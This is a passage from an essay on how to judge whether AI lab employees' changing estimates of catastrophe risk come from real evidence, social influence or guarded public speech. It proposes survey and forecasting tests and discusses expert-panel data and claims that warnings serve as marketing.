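If evidence inside the lab caused employees' risk estimates to fall, the same evidence should lower the estimates of people who don't work there. A lab could record outside researchers' estimates, then let them read its internal safety results under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose employees' estimates fell by ten points over the period the results cover. If the outsiders' estimates fall by eight points, most of the employees' change probably came from learning. If they fall by one, either something else changed the employees'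 minds or the employees read too much into the results. The outsiders should include both worried and unworried people, and the lab should not choose which results they see.

How much insiders know that outsiders don't is a matter of opinion. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that the private information from a lab job would be about as useful to a well-connected outside researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median answer from AI company staff whom Buck asked was similar.

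The guess can be tested without access to secrets. If private evidence makes a lab's staff calmer and most of it soon becomes public, well-informed outsiders should become calmer too, some months later. A gap between the two groups that lasts for years is harder to explain by a head start of 2.5 months. The delay has sometimes been longer, though. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so an employee alarmed by the model in late 2022 would have seemed to outsiders to have changed her mind for no reason until the following spring.

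Employees learn some things that never become public. Buck and Anders think the most important of these concern how companies train models to behave, what problems come up, and how the companies deal with them. Staff also learn which of their leaders are trustworthy, which is hard for outsiders to judge even when nobody is hiding it. Some employees Buck knows have moderately changed their views on misalignment risk because of what they learned about training, while other researchers at frontier labs say the private information made little difference. A small fall in an employee's risk estimate could therefore come from learning, but someone who has gone from 40% to 5% should be able to say what was so reassuring.

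Better forecasts would be another sign that insiders have learned something. Suppose an employee says she became less worried because alignment training works better than outsiders realise. She should then be better than outsiders at predicting how her company's next model will do on independent tests. If she isn't, her explanation looks weaker. The forecasts need to relate to the reason she gives, since predicting a release date only shows that she knows the schedule.

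Success at such forecasts would not show that her risk estimate is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) answered questions about threats to humanity. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers, though the experts did better on AI progress. On four AI measures, they had given what happened an average probability of about 25%, compared with about 10% from the superforecasters. But accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of existential risk. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the year's developments about as well as those who expected them later.

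The investigator can also ask employees why they changed their minds and check whether their reasons include anything new. An employee might say, "Our last three models passed a test that I expected them to fail." Others can check when that happened and judge whether it justifies the change. If she instead says, "I have come to see that the old arguments were too abstract," she may have had a real insight, but the arguments were just as abstract before she took the job, so their abstractness doesn't explain why she changed her mind afterward.

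People can find new facts to support a conclusion they already wanted, so it helps to ask what they would conclude from a result before it arrives. Suppose an employee who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30% thinks a model has an 80% chance of passing a safety test, and says that a pass would lower her estimate to 25%. A failure should then raise it to 50%, because the average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, should equal her current one (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 50 = 30). If she says that a failure would leave her at 30%, since it would only show that the testing works, she is letting the test lower her estimate but not raise it.

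Some changes in risk estimates don't fit well as either learning or rationalization. Carlsmith wrote that when he first used a new generation of models, he felt more convinced at a gut level, although he had expected the models to improve about that much. A recruit who works with powerful models every day might become more worried in the same way, or calmer because nothing terrible happens from week to week. She would have learned no new facts, but she wouldn't necessarily be trying to justify her job.

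### How far views moved outside the labs

A change in lab staff's risk estimates is hard to interpret without knowing how much other people's estimates changed over the same period. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute project designed to record such changes. It surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month and collects both their forecasts and their reasons.

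In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists used a scale on which 7 means the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times:

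| Group | Average, summer 2025 | Average, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. Over those nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than a point. It is therefore not unusual for a few lab employees to change their minds sharply in their first year.

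The same news can bring two groups' views closer together, especially if one group expected less of AI to begin with. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17, though most of them presumably don't work together. If they had been the staff of two merged companies, an observer might have attributed the change to the influence of new colleagues.

These forecasts concern the size of AI's effects, which could be good or bad, so they can't be converted into risk estimates. A later LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), suggests how the two might be connected. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Suppose, for simplicity, that these are the only two possibilities. Someone who accepts both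 figures and raises her estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% would double her estimate of catastrophe from 4% to 8%, without changing her view of how dangerous a given AI would be. Lab employees who see early that progress is speeding up could become more worried in this way, and the rest of the field should follow once it sees the same thing.

Arguments can also change people's minds when nothing new has happened. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13.

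Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose between broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer.

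Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

The fall in the experts' estimates came from only two people. Otherwise the pattern fits learning, since the arguments were new to only some of the audience. It would also fit persuasion by a confident speaker, which newcomers are less able to resist. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard such a talk may feel pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously. There was no comparison group, and no later survey to show how long the change lasted.

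In Field's experiment, a short written passage had no clear effect on AI experts, which suggests that an hour in a room with the speaker has more influence, at least on people who chose to come. A lab recruit spends thousands of hours among colleagues. If one evening can move an audience by six points, conversation alone could move a recruit by ten points in the first year at a lab, without any wish to justify the job. An investigator could separate the two explanations by comparing recruits with contractors or visiting researchers who hear the same conversations but have less pay and reputation at stake.

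### What people say under their own names

None of these tests is reliable on public statements if people guard what they say. The researcher whose stated estimate went from 30% to 15% and back to 30% might have believed 30% throughout and understated it while she worked for the lab. Her stated estimates would then move with no fall in uncertainty, which would look like bad reasoning even though her private estimate never changed.

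Communications rules encourage guarded speech. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind said in an online discussion that large companies tend to let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them to be careful. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. Someone who embarrasses the company would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might risk being fired only if they gave them anyway. The researcher said he keeps to true statements and avoids subjects where he can't say anything worthwhile. He advised listeners to assume that anyone who represents a large company isn't fully speaking their mind.

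This kind of caution mostly leads to silence and mild wording, so comparing stated probabilities may not reveal it. An employee can talk honestly for an hour about promising alignment research and never mention that she thinks the AI race should stop. A critic in the same discussion objected that such interviews leave the public believing scientists have things under control.

Employees may also keep quiet for reasons other than fear for their jobs. The DeepMind researcher worried that public criticism would lead executives to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. Someone who hopes to reduce AI risk by persuading those executives has more reason to keep quiet the more worried she is about that risk. Another researcher, though, recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while at OpenAI, even at a time when leaving would hardly have mattered to them.

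The most direct test compares named with anonymous answers. An investigator could divide a workplace's staff at random, ask half for an estimate that will appear under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. The invented results below show how much difference this could make:

| Workplace | Named average | Anonymous average |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 12% | 20% |
| Nonprofit that campaigns against the labs | 55% | 45% |
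| Gap | 43 points | 25 points |

When people guard their speech, lab staff sound calmer than they are, and campaigners sound more alarmed than they are. A nonprofit's donors and supporters may expect great concern, so an employee who puts the risk at 10% may seem not to belong. A lab's safety team could feel the same pressure, as could everyone at a lab whose leaders often talk about the danger. An investigator who assumes that people only understate their worries would adjust some estimates in the wrong direction.

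Employees have to believe that the survey is anonymous. Almost a quarter of the first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, although Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In a team of ten, a job title and a starting year may be enough to identify someone.

One solution is to disguise worried employees' answers with a coin toss. The investigator asks whether the employee's estimate is above 20%, and everyone tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes whatever they believe, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 65% say yes, about 50 points come from those who got heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of the staff have estimates above 20%. Nobody can tell whether a person who says yes is worried or just got heads, but anyone who says no reveals an estimate of 20% or less. At a nonprofit where low estimates are awkward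 to admit, those who get heads should say no instead. The coin tosses make the result less precise, and with 100 respondents the true share could easily be almost 20 points higher or lower.

Another approach is to compare what people say before and after they leave a company. Exit terms like OpenAI's old ones sometimes kept people from talking freely even after they left, so it also helps to compare their statements before and after a company withdraws such terms. If people who left long before suddenly become more critical once the company releases them, neither a new job nor new colleagues can explain the timing.

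Timing also helps separate guarded speech from drift that wears off after a person leaves a role. In the earlier model, people move a fifth of the way toward their colleagues' average each year. A researcher who gives a risk estimate of 28% when she leaves a lab for an organisation that averages 40% would therefore reach only about 30% after a year. If she says 40% in her first week, she was probably guarding her speech at the lab, or she had already changed her mind and left because of it.

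If a researcher gives a higher risk estimate after leaving her employer, a sealed record could show whether she had been guarding her speech or changed her mind later. While still employed, she would give a dated estimate to an independent body that promises not to open it until she leaves. If her public estimate at the time was 28%, a sealed estimate of 40% would mean she was guarding her speech, and one of 28% would mean she changed her mind later. The record would also protect against error from former employees who sincerely remember being more worried than they were.

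### The charge that warnings are marketing

Lab employees can have reasons to sound more alarmed than they are. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger posted that Jacob Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. According to Axios, many people saw the post as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and that may make investors willing to pay more for the company's shares.

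If employees exaggerated for this reason, their named estimates should be higher than their anonymous ones, especially among those with the most shares. Their estimates should also have risen as the sale approached and fallen after they sold. Comparing named and anonymous estimates is an imperfect test, because a shareholder who wants the published average to be frightening has the same reason to exaggerate in an anonymous survey.

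The known facts about these two men count against the charge. Hubinger had worked at MIRI, where concern about extinction was normal, long before Anthropic had shares to sell to the public. Admitting that there is no plan also damages a company that presents itself as the careful one. Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by resigning early. Axios points out that influential people in the field have given similar warnings for years.

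A company can still benefit from sincere warnings by choosing who gets to speak. If a lab with 100 researchers lets only the ten most worried give interviews, the public will hear a higher average risk estimate than the staff hold, even though every speaker is honest. Choosing the ten calmest would make the public average too low. An investigator could detect either policy by surveying all staff anonymously and checking whether those allowed to speak publicly give different estimates from the staff as a whole.
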